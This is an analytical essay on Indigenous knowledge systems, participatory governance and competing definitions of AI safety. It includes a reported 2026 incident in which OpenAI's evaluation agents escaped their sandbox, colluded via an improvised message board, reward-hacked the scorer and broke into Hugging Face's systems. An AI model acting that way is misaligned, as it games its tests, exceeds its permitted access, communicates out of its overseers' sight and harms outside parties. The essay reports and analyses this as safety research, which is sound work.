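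Advocates who draw on kaitiakitanga, the Māori concept of guardianship, argue that developers should be accountable for how an AI system affects land, water and future generations. Some apply the concept to data as well. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, releases its language data under a "kaitiakitanga licence" that reserves the benefits for Māori.

The Diné (Navajo) word **hózhó** is harder to translate. It refers to a state of harmony, balance, beauty and wellbeing, and to the way of living that maintains it. In 2010, Michelle Kahn-John, a Diné nurse and researcher, identified six attributes of hózhó: spirituality, respect, reciprocity, discipline, thinking and relationships. Hózhó takes discipline and thought, and ceremonies help restore it, so it is more than the pleasant mood that the English word "harmony" can suggest. Its advocates argue that developers should therefore judge a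 system by its effect on the balance between people, their community and the natural world, and repair any damage. By this standard, a system that satisfied each user but set relatives against each other would fail.

**Ubuntu** is a philosophy of the Bantu-speaking peoples of southern Africa, who form majorities in several countries, so many people would not call them Indigenous in the UN's sense. It is commonly expressed in Zulu as the idea that a person is a person through other persons. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi argues that AI inherited a Western belief that rationality makes someone a person, which Europeans had used to deny full personhood to women and colonised peoples. If people become persons through each other, a system can do wrong by damaging their relationships even when it violates no individual's privacy. Mhlambi wants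 the people affected to take part in design, and he objects to business models that gather data and power in a few hands.

In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), Birhane, a cognitive scientist who also co-wrote *Power to the People?*, draws on ubuntu, Black feminist thought and research on how minds depend on bodies and surroundings. Her relational ethics asks developers to start with the people a system harms most and to put understanding ahead of prediction. If a bank's model predicted that people in one district would default on their loans, she would want the bank to find out why before turning them down. She also thinks developers have to keep revisiting fairness rather than settle it with a single test.

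**Two-Eyed Seeing**, or *Etuaptmumk*, is a way of working that Albert Marshall, an elder of the Mi'kmaq in Atlantic Canada, proposed in 2004. He developed it with Murdena Marshall, also a Mi'kmaw elder, and the biologist Cheryl Bartlett. It means learning to see with one eye through the strengths of Indigenous knowledge and with the other through the strengths of Western knowledge, and using both together for everyone's benefit. Neither kind of knowledge is treated as mere input to the other. For example, a team studying caribou would let the elders' account stand on its own rather than feed their observations into a statistical model as one more variable. The team would then show where that account differs from the model's and have both the elders and the modellers investigate the difference.

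### Ray and Ray's derivation

Ray and Ray (2026), in *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance*, try to turn kaitiakitanga and hózhó into rules for AI. Shawn Ray had explained the reasoning in a preprint of the same title (Ray, 2024). He argues that kaitiakitanga makes people responsible for nature and for future generations, and that because AI affects both, developers should assess a system's environmental impact at every stage of its life. Because hózhó is about balance and the connections between things, he argues that developers should avoid bias and discrimination. He also recommends that they set up community advisory boards, since the Navajo often make decisions collectively.

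The step from guardianship to impact assessment is reasonable, but it loses much of what guardianship involves. Consultants can assess the impact on a river they have never seen, and the developer can then proceed whatever they find. The connection between balance and avoiding bias is weaker. People can live in apparent harmony with a biased system if nobody complains, and those who do complain will disturb the harmony. An advisory board, which the developer may ignore, is a poor substitute for collective decision-making.

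The preprint also reduces both concepts to "interconnectedness" and draws nearly the same recommendations from each. Its impact assessments, bias checks and advisory boards could have come from ordinary AI ethics, without either concept. The more distinctive ideas get less attention. Ray suggests that a model for managing water should take account of *mauri*, or life force, as well as chemistry, but he doesn't explain how the model would do this or who would judge the mauri. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports that Ray and Ray also think Indigenous knowledge gives people grounds to question whether a proposed model justifies its environmental harm at all, which goes further than asking a developer to make the same model more efficiently.

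The preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, argues that developers should respect knowledge of particular places, but it makes some bad mistakes about places itself. Its first example of kaitiakitanga in practice is Māori tribes' restoration of the Whitefish River, which is in North America. It also places Lewis at the University of Toronto, although he works at Concordia University in Montreal.

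Ray and Ray claim that integrating Indigenous knowledge "prevents project failure" in Indigenous contexts. According to Mongabay, they also accept that their governance proposals remain theoretical until communities validate or refine them. Mongabay mentions a planned Google data centre in Chile that did not go ahead after widespread local protests over matters such as water. That case suggests that ignoring local values can cause a project to fail, but not that adopting them would have saved this one.

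### From a value to a specification

The Hawaiian pod of Abundant Intelligences wants to build a tool that advises people on caring for soil, drawing on both soil science and Hawaiian practice. Lewis and colleagues criticise existing tools for focusing on extractive productivity. The pod's central concepts are *aloha ʻāina*, reverence for a living landscape, and *ʻāina momona*, the deliberate cultivation of abundance. The pod's engineers might have to write a specification for guardianship of the soil across generations.

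A conventional tool might choose the farming plan with the largest discounted harvest,

H = Σ h_t / (1.05)^t,

where h_t is the harvest in year t and the tool values each year's harvest 5 per cent less than the one before. A tonne of taro in 75 years' time then counts for about as much as 26 kilograms today, so the tool has almost no reason to protect the soil for the farmer's great-grandchildren.

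The engineers could require the soil to be at least as rich after 75 years, or roughly three generations, as it is now. The tool would still look for large harvests but would reject any plan that broke this rule. This changes what the software optimises, and the change comes directly from the value. But sugar plantations exhausted a good deal of Hawaiian soil, and a rule that starts from today's condition would make that damaged soil the standard, whereas ʻāina momona means creating abundance. The requirement also leaves out the relationship in which people care for land that cares for them.

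Next they need a measure, and might choose the percentage of organic carbon in the top 30 centimetres of soil. Laboratories can measure carbon cheaply, and soil with more of it is often more fertile. But the tool might then recommend digging in charcoal, which raises the carbon reading whether or not the soil recovers. The measure also leaves out the stream below the field and anything an experienced grower notices that laboratory tests don't detect.

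They could then test each plan by simulating it 1,000 times with different weather, and accept it if the soil has no net loss of carbon in at least 950 runs. Somebody has to choose that 95 per cent threshold, and it matters whether that is a Hawaiian grower or a software company. The simulation can include only the droughts, pests and farming methods that its makers thought of. Worse, once a plan has passed, its owner may feel entitled to stop watching the soil, although guardianship obliges each generation to keep watching and to change course when needed.

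The engineers could recover part of what they lost if local practitioners chose an older and richer baseline, added signs of health that they trust, repeated the test every few years and had the power to withdraw the tool. But these improvements all work by giving decisions back to people, since software can be built to stay within a limit that follows from guardianship but can't take on the guardian's role.

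### Objections

The same difficulty arises with language models. A general ethic does not determine a training objective, because preference training needs someone to choose between two answers. If a user asks a chatbot whether to report her brother for drink-driving, two raters who both believe in hózhó might disagree, with one preferring the answer that keeps the family together and the other preferring the answer that keeps strangers safe on the road.

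Advocates can fairly reply that the principles in existing constitutions are often just as vague, and developers train models on them anyway. But a model told to follow kaitiakitanga would probably rely on the government reports and tourist websites in its training text, which may have little to do with what a particular Māori tribe means by the word. Naming an Indigenous principle in a constitution therefore achieves little without people who know how to apply it.

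Another objection is that the resulting requirements are not new. In 1987 the UN's Brundtland Commission defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs, which would lead to much the same rule about soil. Advocates can answer that everyone has more reason to trust a conclusion that separate traditions have reached, and that people may be more willing to follow a rule they recognise as their own. These are good reasons to consult Indigenous thinkers, but advocates who rely on them concede that Indigenous knowledge has not changed the design.

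A better reply is to name a requirement that does change the design, such as provenance. Wiremu Doherty, who heads a Māori institution of higher education, told a meeting of Abundant Intelligences that AI often lacks "regard for time and provenance", which are critical values in the Māori world. A general language model blends its training text into billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably make it attribute a story to its teller or restrict the story to those entitled to hear it. A developer who took provenance seriously would keep such knowledge in a separate store, with its source and conditions of use attached, and let the model retrieve it only with permission. Keegan's proposal for controlled access is a step towards this. Businesses already restrict confidential files in a similar way, but applying the technique to cultural knowledge would rule out the usual practice of training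 on whatever data is available.

Some Indigenous people doubt that their knowledge can be put into a machine at all. Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, told Mongabay that this knowledge rests on thousands of years of observing landscapes, weather and seasons. She said AI might provide information about Indigenous communities but would "never be an extension of our existence". If knowing how to care for a spring includes living beside it and answering to the neighbours, a database entry about the spring leaves out part of that knowledge.

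Lewis and colleagues partly agree. They want to place AI within Indigenous knowledge frameworks, under a community's care, rather than put the knowledge into AI. But Abundant Intelligences plans to put knowledge into machine-readable form, so Horseherder's objection still partly applies. Sapignoli and Hudson describe three meetings in New Zealand in 2020 which suggest that the setting affects how people discuss AI. Participants in a university meeting room talked about its risks and benefits, while those who restored a carved post or shared a kava ceremony raised deeper questions, such as whether any gods were associated with AI. This is weak evidence, because there were only three meetings and each had different participants.

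Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori expert on data sovereignty, objects to scholars lumping Indigenous peoples together. He told Mongabay that treating kaitiakitanga and hózhó as "equivalent units" in a comparison was itself an expression of colonialism and lost the specific content of both. The phrase "Indigenous values" can also hide differences within a single people. Horseherder points out that Navajo in high deserts and river valleys have their own local knowledge. Lewis and colleagues accept that Indigenous peoples do not share one set of values, and their pods each work with particular communities. They still generalise when they call most Indigenous knowledge relational, though they could hardly propose a common research programme otherwise. Taiuru does not argue against Indigenous involvement in AI, and he fears that Indigenous people will be left behind if they don't speak out.

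### The New Zealand dispute over mātauranga Māori and science

The clearest public argument about whether knowledge systems are comparable was over New Zealand's school qualifications, not AI. In 2021 the government was revising them and wanted *mātauranga Māori*, the Māori knowledge system, to have equal status with other bodies of knowledge. A working group also proposed that science pupils discuss the view that science was a Western European invention and evidence of European dominance over Māori.

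In July seven professors at the University of Auckland replied with a letter to the *New Zealand Listener*, "In Defence of Science". One of them, the biochemist Garth Cooper, is Māori. They wrote that Indigenous knowledge was critical to preserving culture and had a key role in management and policy. But they said it "falls far short of what we can define as science itself" in discovering universal, empirical truths. They thought it patronising to tell Indigenous pupils otherwise, and they worried that the proposals would encourage mistrust of science.

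Critics thought the professors' letter misdescribed both mātauranga and science. The Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, rejected what it called a narrow and outmoded definition of science, and more than 2,000 people signed an open letter by the scientists Siouxsie Wiles and Shaun Hendy. Many critics added that Māori researchers already had a hard time in universities and that the professors' letter made it harder. When the Royal Society looked into complaints against the professors who were its fellows, their supporters saw this as punishment for an opinion. The society took no disciplinary action, but Cooper and the philosopher Robert Nola resigned from it in 2022.

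Part of the quarrel came from the word "parity". A school can give two subjects equal time and respect without holding that they produce the same kind of truth. The professors and their critics disagreed about whether some of mātauranga consists of empirical findings. The professors said little against respecting it, and their critics did not generally claim that all of it was empirical. Dan Hikuroa, a Māori earth scientist, had argued in 2017 that mātauranga includes knowledge produced by methods consistent with science, though Māori explain it through their own worldview.

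Hikuroa's best-known example is a stream near the town of Matatā, which Māori tradition describes as a giant lizard that flicks its tail from side to side. In 2005 heavy rain sent boulders and mud down the valleys there, destroying houses. The local *marae*, or Māori meeting grounds, escaped because earlier generations had built them out of the tail's reach. The professors could reply that geologists can explain why the stream shifts and predict where others will do so, while the story covers one place. Hikuroa could answer that the story was based on observation and that people lost houses because it was ignored.

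An AI system that maps flood risk could use the lizard story as evidence of where debris has gone before, and geologists could check the story against old deposits. The two knowledge systems are comparable to that extent. But kaitiakitanga and hózhó mostly involve claims such as that people owe the stream care, which deposits can't confirm or refute.

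## The view that wider participation makes AI safer and its rules more legitimate

People who favour wider participation usually want the public, and especially marginalised communities, to take part in testing AI systems and setting the rules for them. This is a smaller demand than a veto or a new idea of intelligence. They often argue both that participation makes AI safer and that it makes the rules more legitimate. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, the expertise needed to reduce harm "effectively and legitimately" often lies outside the companies that develop AI models.

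The claims that wider participation makes AI safer and that it makes AI's rules more legitimate need separate arguments, because reducing harm effectively is a technical aim and doing so legitimately is a matter of fair process.

### The argument from knowledge

The argument that participation makes AI safer has four premises:

1. Some failures of AI systems appear only in particular languages, places or circumstances.
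2. The people who live with these failures notice them, and developers often don't.
3. Participation lets those people tell developers what they know.
4. Developers fix the failures they hear about.

Developers might miss such failures when they test at random. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 requests, always about the same local remedy, a team that tests 10,000 random requests has a slightly under 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000), but a nurse whose patients use the remedy might see it within a week.

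But the team could also hire a pharmacist, or have another model write requests about remedies from every country. A community's contribution therefore depends on how many failures it finds that nobody else would have found for the same money. If a developer's testers find 80 failures and a community group finds 30, 25 of which the testers also found, the group has added five. The argument from knowledge would fail if the overlap were usually that large, or if developers ignored the extra reports. Researchers can test this, and some have run experiments on who detects harm.

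Affected people can also miss an AI system's failures. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores from an algorithm used in US health care with medical records, and showed that it was less likely to refer Black patients for extra help than equally sick white patients. A Black patient who got no referral had no way of knowing that a white patient with the same illnesses had got one. Participation is therefore likely to work better for failures that people can see, such as nonsense in their own language, than for unfairness that appears only when many cases are compared.

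### The argument from legitimacy

The other argument has three premises:

1. Releasing an AI system exposes people to risk, including people who never use it.
2. How much risk is acceptable depends partly on values, so technical experts can't settle it alone.
3. Nobody should impose a serious risk on others without giving them some say.

The people who bear a risk should therefore help decide whether to take it. Like the case for consent, this argument does not depend on accuracy, so counting failures could not refute it.

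Critics have to dispute the premises instead, and the one about having a say is the most open to challenge. Drivers impose risks on pedestrians without asking them, and most people accept this because elected legislatures make the traffic laws. If ordinary lawmaking gives people enough of a say, an AI developer only has to obey the law. Advocates can answer that the US Congress does not represent people in Nairobi who bear the risks of an American model. That answer is weaker for marginalised communities inside the United States, whose members can vote, although others can outvote them.

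Majority voting is also a problem for advocates of wider participation, since it may not protect minorities. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town where 80 per cent of people think a proposed mosque belongs to a false religion. If the town votes on every building, the mosque will probably never be built. A public vote on what a chatbot may say about a minority's religion could also go against the minority. This is a stronger objection to majority voting than to the argument from legitimacy, which gives a say to those who bear the risk. Deaf people, for instance, could have the main say over a sign-language translator. But nearly everyone bears some risk from a general chatbot, so somebody has to decide whose risk counts for more.

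The argument from legitimacy also offers Indigenous peoples less than the authority they claim, because it gives them only a share in the decision.

The safety and legitimacy arguments can conflict. Patients who live hours from the nearest specialist may knowingly accept a diagnostic tool that makes many mistakes, because the alternative is no diagnosis. Letting them choose would make the decision more legitimate without making the tool more accurate.

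### What different advocates add

In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting on AI safety and open models in San Francisco, the Columbia Convening, with more than 45 experts and practitioners. The proceedings, by François, Péran and colleagues (2025), *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, give four reasons for collective input:

- It brings out insights and ideas that developers would miss.
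- It offsets developers' conflicts of interest and biases.
- It respects the democratic principle that people affected by AI should have a voice in it.
- It strengthens public laboratories and independent researchers, so that knowledge and influence do not collect in a few large companies.

The reasons about insight and democracy match the arguments from knowledge and legitimacy. The reason about conflicts of interest may be the most persuasive of the four, since a company that loses money by delaying a release is a poor judge of whether to delay. But it supports any independent check, including one by an auditor with no connection to a marginalised community. A public laboratory could also flourish without consulting the public.

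François and colleagues acknowledge open questions, including whether to pay participants. They cite research on blood donation to suggest that payment can make people less willing to take part, but unpaid participation can become free labour. They also prefer methods that communities can use directly, such as writing their own text for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Guidelines for raters are less direct because they put someone else between the community and the model.

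In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson give a reason to believe the argument from knowledge. They criticise large AI companies for cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current systems while reportedly investing heavily in technical safety research. They argue that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, can limit the dangers of advanced AI. If a model's safety depends on the clinic or court that uses it, laboratory tests alone will miss some failures. The word "only" seems too strong, because a safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent could work much the same way everywhere.

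A sociotechnical approach can also leave communities out. In November 2023 Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and researchers who study fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). In its account of the meeting, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, calls community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much work on AI safety but does not specify exactly what their role should be.

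In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) are mostly concerned with including more researchers. They reviewed published work on AI safety and found a great deal of research on practical problems with current systems. They worry that presenting the field as mainly about existential risks, such as human extinction, will put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

Their review also draws on older safety fields, including aviation, which may be the best precedent for the argument from knowledge. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. François and colleagues want communities to help design systems for reporting AI incidents. However, pilots are trained to recognise a near miss, while a chatbot's users may not realise that it has misled them.

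### An African agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that greater African participation would make AI safer and its rules more legitimate. Most Africans are not Indigenous in the UN's sense, and the paper bases its case on Africa's lack of influence over international rules.

Segun and colleagues describe some failures that would be hard to anticipate from California. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile-money scams. During the Tigray war in Ethiopia, Meta's content moderation failed to flag hate speech. The researchers want an early-warning system that can spot incitement in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo, and tests of AI systems in at least 25 African languages. They warn that rules made without African perspectives may not address the continent's problems.

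They also show that knowing about a failure may not be enough. Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, so African researchers struggle to run complex tests on the most advanced models. Institutions are also scarce. An international index found some activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. The evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023, so the number is probably higher now. Kenya was the only country with a government framework, government action and activity by other organisations.

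The plan has five parts: policy based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education, the early-warning system, and an annual African Union forum. The forum would give governments more influence, but governments are also on the list of risks. Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will misuse facial recognition for surveillance, and a seat for Uganda at an international meeting might not help them. The plan partly addresses this by calling for legal safeguards and community participation, but it does not explain what would happen if a government refused them.

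### What counts as a catastrophe

People involved in AI safety also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. In 2023 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, used "AI risk" to cover threats to humanity as a whole and to individuals, communities and the most vulnerable (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*). Mike Solana, of the investment firm Founders Fund, complained about such broad definitions in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. He saw an obvious difference between threats to civilisation and an image generator drawing too few mechanics in headscarves. The difference is real, but a wrongful arrest or a missed cancer would have been harder to dismiss than his example.

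The standard definition of an existential risk, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A disaster that killed a billion people would not qualify if humanity later recovered.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised this approach in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They thought it vital to study global catastrophes, but objected that the words "potential" and "desirable" bring one vision of the future, with very advanced technology and vast numbers of people, into what looks like a measure of danger. Someone with that vision could regard a peaceful world that never developed such technology as a catastrophe. Few people share the vision, and those who do are not representative of humanity. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study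 how humanity might die out separately from which future is best, and wanted more democratic control over the resulting policies. Their argument is mainly that the definition of the risk lacks legitimacy.

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, questions whether catastrophe lies in the future. In *Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), which is about climate change and not AI, he considers stories of a coming world of lost species, forced migration and social collapse. He argues that colonists already inflicted these things on many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose descendants live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia. Disease and violence after 1492 may have killed nine-tenths of the people in the Americas. This was not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because humanity as a whole recovered.

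Whyte has also warned that people who call a crisis urgent and unprecedented often use it to excuse new wrongs against Indigenous peoples, such as building energy projects on their land without their consent. An AI company could similarly cite urgency to justify building a data centre quickly. Whyte's history gives Indigenous peoples a good reason to ask who declared the emergency and who will bear the burden of the response, although it does not explain how to control an advanced AI system.

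*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes the usual reply, which is that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". The quotation is from Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on such risks. Extinction would destroy every Indigenous people too, but that does not mean it should always come first. If AI had one chance in a thousand of causing extinction, the expected loss would be about seven of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Languages are a crude stand-in for peoples, but AI could conceivably help to kill off seven languages by other means. The order of priorities depends on whether the end of one people is a catastrophe, which is a question of values, and on probabilities that nobody knows.

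### Silva and Oduro's count of papers

Silva and Oduro argue that researchers label a harm "catastrophe" or "bias" according to who suffers, not how badly. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were humanity itself. To test the idea, they collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. About 77 per cent came from machine-learning conferences, 21 per cent from language-processing conferences and 2.5 per cent from three conferences on ethics and society.

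A language model classified each paper as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A related model then reread the safety and ethics papers and dropped those in which safety or ethics was a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded the papers' methods, the harms they mentioned and whether they mentioned race.

Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. That put it ahead of ethics, at 6.0 per cent. The two classes looked very different:

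| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| draw on systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| mention harm from AI to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Six of the eight mentioned race only as an attribute in a dataset. One of the other two drew on Indigenous ways of knowing to discuss the control of artificial general intelligence.

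The count also provides some evidence against the idea that safety researchers care about extinction instead of racism. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Nearly three-quarters were about red teaming, training models to behave as intended, or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). Most safety researchers at these conferences seem to write about models and say little in their abstracts about either kind of harm.

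### How much of the contrast survives

Part of the contrast comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They told the model to class research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups as ethics, and research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety. Work on social bias in language models counted as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Each paper could have only one class, so a paper about harm to a group would nearly always count as ethics rather than safety.

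Another rule lowered the figure for safety. A paper that mentioned only catastrophic risk, or "harmful content" in general, did not count as mentioning harm to people. This could apply even to a paper on preventing an engineered pandemic.

Silva and Oduro concede that the finding that race research belongs to ethics is "partly true by construction". They rely instead on three measures which they say don't depend on the classes, but only one of these is close to independent:

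- **Mentions of race in safety papers.** The definitions determined which papers counted as safety papers, so this measure does depend on them.
- **Vocabulary.** Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. But the model that judged the language already knew each paper's class.
- **Place of publication.** The three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the race-focused papers, though they published only 2.5 per cent of all papers. The four machine-learning conferences, which published most of the safety research, had just 30 of the 254.

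To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family repeat the work on samples. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The models agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper mentioned social harm. Chance would have produced about 50 per cent, so κ was 0.70, which is reasonably good. They also agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side issue. But most papers passed that test, so chance agreement was higher and κ was only 0.46. The κ for whether a paper named Black communities was 0.91.

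One of the two researchers then judged 131 disagreements between the models and upheld the original label in 96. Nobody checked a sample of the labels the models agreed on, and both models used the same definitions. The validation therefore shows that the models applied the definitions reasonably consistently, but it does not test whether the definitions were fair.

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller classified many of the same papers using a broader definition of safety, which gives a rough idea of how much the definitions matter. Of the 1,882 matched papers they labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's model labelled only 27 per cent as safety and about 10 per cent, some 180 papers, as ethics. If all 180 mentioned harm to people and were counted as safety papers instead, the share of safety papers that mention harm would rise from 11 to about 18 per cent, still far below 78 per cent. But Roytburg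 and Miller also assigned each paper to either safety or ethics, so their classifications may share some of the same bias.

The findings that safety research has grown and that race research is concentrated at ethics conferences hold up well under these checks. The gap between 11 and 78 per cent probably reflects a real difference, but its size is weak evidence of how much each field cares about people. The 94 per cent for automated metrics is hard to interpret because Silva and Oduro did not report the figure for the rest of machine learning, where such metrics are standard.

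Only about 1 per cent of safety papers study people, and this figure matters most to the argument from knowledge. The definitions of the classes don't mention methods, so they explain less of this gap. Affected people may know about failures that developers miss, but safety researchers at these conferences rarely ask them, or at least rarely say so in an abstract. The count doesn't show whether researchers would learn much by asking, or how often safety papers involve Indigenous peoples.

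## The views that inclusion changes little

Two groups of sceptics doubt that inclusion changes much, for different reasons. One thinks the worst dangers of AI are engineering problems, and that whom developers consult won't affect whether they solve them. The other thinks communities should have far more power over AI, and that participation as companies and researchers practise it gives them very little.

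### The argument that the worst dangers are technical

The engineering argument is about catastrophic misuse and loss of control, the narrow sense of AI safety. It has three premises:

1. Nearly everyone wants to prevent a catastrophe, so developers don't need to consult anyone about the goal.
2. Whether a safeguard works depends on how models and computers behave.
3. Consultation uses up time and expert attention, which are scarce.

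Safety teams should therefore spend that time on the safeguards. For example, developers test AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in a sealed-off computing environment called a sandbox. Agents can escape through a flaw in the sandbox no matter how many communities the developer consulted. Wide consultation about biological weapons could even do harm, because explaining which knowledge a model must withhold tells more people what to look for.

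The engineering argument is often implicit in how researchers define their problem. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, which leaves open who the operator should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked for less in 2022. He wanted only a powerful AI that did something useful without killing people on a vast scale, not one that could settle moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. If the aim is that modest, it hardly matters whose values define success. Neither man was writing about consulting communities, and the engineering argument goes further than either of them did.

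Some evidence supports the premise that inclusion is burdensome. For *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues interviewed five researchers with experience of participatory AI projects. One had left out a group with a stake in the project because of obstacles such as ethics approval, which could have added years to the study. But the researcher regretted the decision and thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

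### The Hugging Face break-in

A recent containment failure is a fair test of the engineering argument. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit software weaknesses, the agents got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote it with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

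About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. Many agents believed their assigned tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title as METR's report. The attack became part of that effort, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains.

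Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists the main causes that OpenAI gave, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. The agents also communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some difficult tasks came "without a safe exit". In its technical report, OpenAI says it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities.

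*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI blocked the access it had detected, but the agents found other routes. When their activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not know about the message board.

The table lists each of these causes with a judgement on whether consulting communities could have changed it. Neither METR nor OpenAI made these judgements.

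| Cause | Could community consultation have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the software around the sandbox | No. Security engineers have to find them. |
| Reward hacking and excessive persistence | Very unlikely. The remedy lies in how developers train and score models. |
| Tasks with no safe way to give up | Very unlikely. The people who design the test can add one. |
| Agents messaging each other and adopting each other's goals | No. Developers need better isolation and monitoring. |
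| Safeguards disabled for the test | Possibly. Somebody decided that the measurement was worth the risk. |
| Testing continued after the warnings in May | Possibly, if outsiders had known of the warnings and could have stopped the test. |

The sceptics' view holds up well on this test. Most of the causes are engineering problems, and an Aboriginal clinic or a deaf association would have had nothing special to contribute to solving them. The last two are decisions about risk, but a community panel is not the obvious remedy for those either, because it would have needed access to confidential records, people who could interpret them and the power to halt the work.

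Even METR's investigators struggled with the records. Mother Jones reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the hack, because they didn't have time to read everything by hand. They did not notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. An auditor with no connection to any marginalised community could carry out those investigations.

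The speed of AI progress also counts against consultation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, expects extremely rapid advances in AI within six months. If she is right, a two-year consultation will produce advice about models that developers have already replaced.

This is only one incident, and its causes happened to be inside a company's own computers. Inclusion would matter more if a weapons safeguard failed in a language its developers don't speak.

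### How much risk to accept

The usual reply, from the argument from legitimacy, is that engineers can't settle how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it or what counts as a failure. Suppose a test is worth $2 million to a developer and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay a tenth. The expected damage is $5 million, but the developer's expected share is $500,000. The developer therefore expects to gain from the test, even though it is an expected loss for everyone taken together. Two engineers could agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether to run the test.

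Hugging Face was in roughly this position, since it bore the risk of a test that another company chose to run. It is not a marginalised community, but a village clinic with weak computer security could be exposed in the same way and would find it harder to recover.

The warnings in May show why the definition of failure matters too. Agents had left each other notes and reached the internet, apparently without hurting anyone outside OpenAI. Reasonable people might disagree about whether this was a fault to repair or a reason to stop testing. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI has since admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

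The reply shows that narrow safety isn't purely technical, but not that AI companies should consult communities about it, since ordinary lawmaking may be enough. Birhane and colleagues, who favour participation, similarly argue that people in a democracy hold rights against those who decide, and that participation organised by private companies can't replace law on matters of serious public concern. But a law only helps if it covers the model in question. According to Constantin, European rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed for most of the attack.

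### Participation-washing

The other sceptics want communities to have more power and complain that participation often fails to provide it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned the field against "participation-washing". Birhane and colleagues use the term for efforts that only look like participation, are badly run, or use participants' voices to support aims already fixed. Suppose a company has decided to release a medical chatbot. It holds three workshops with disabled patients and changes the size of the text. It then advertises the product as "co-designed", gaining the patients' endorsement although they influenced only the text size.

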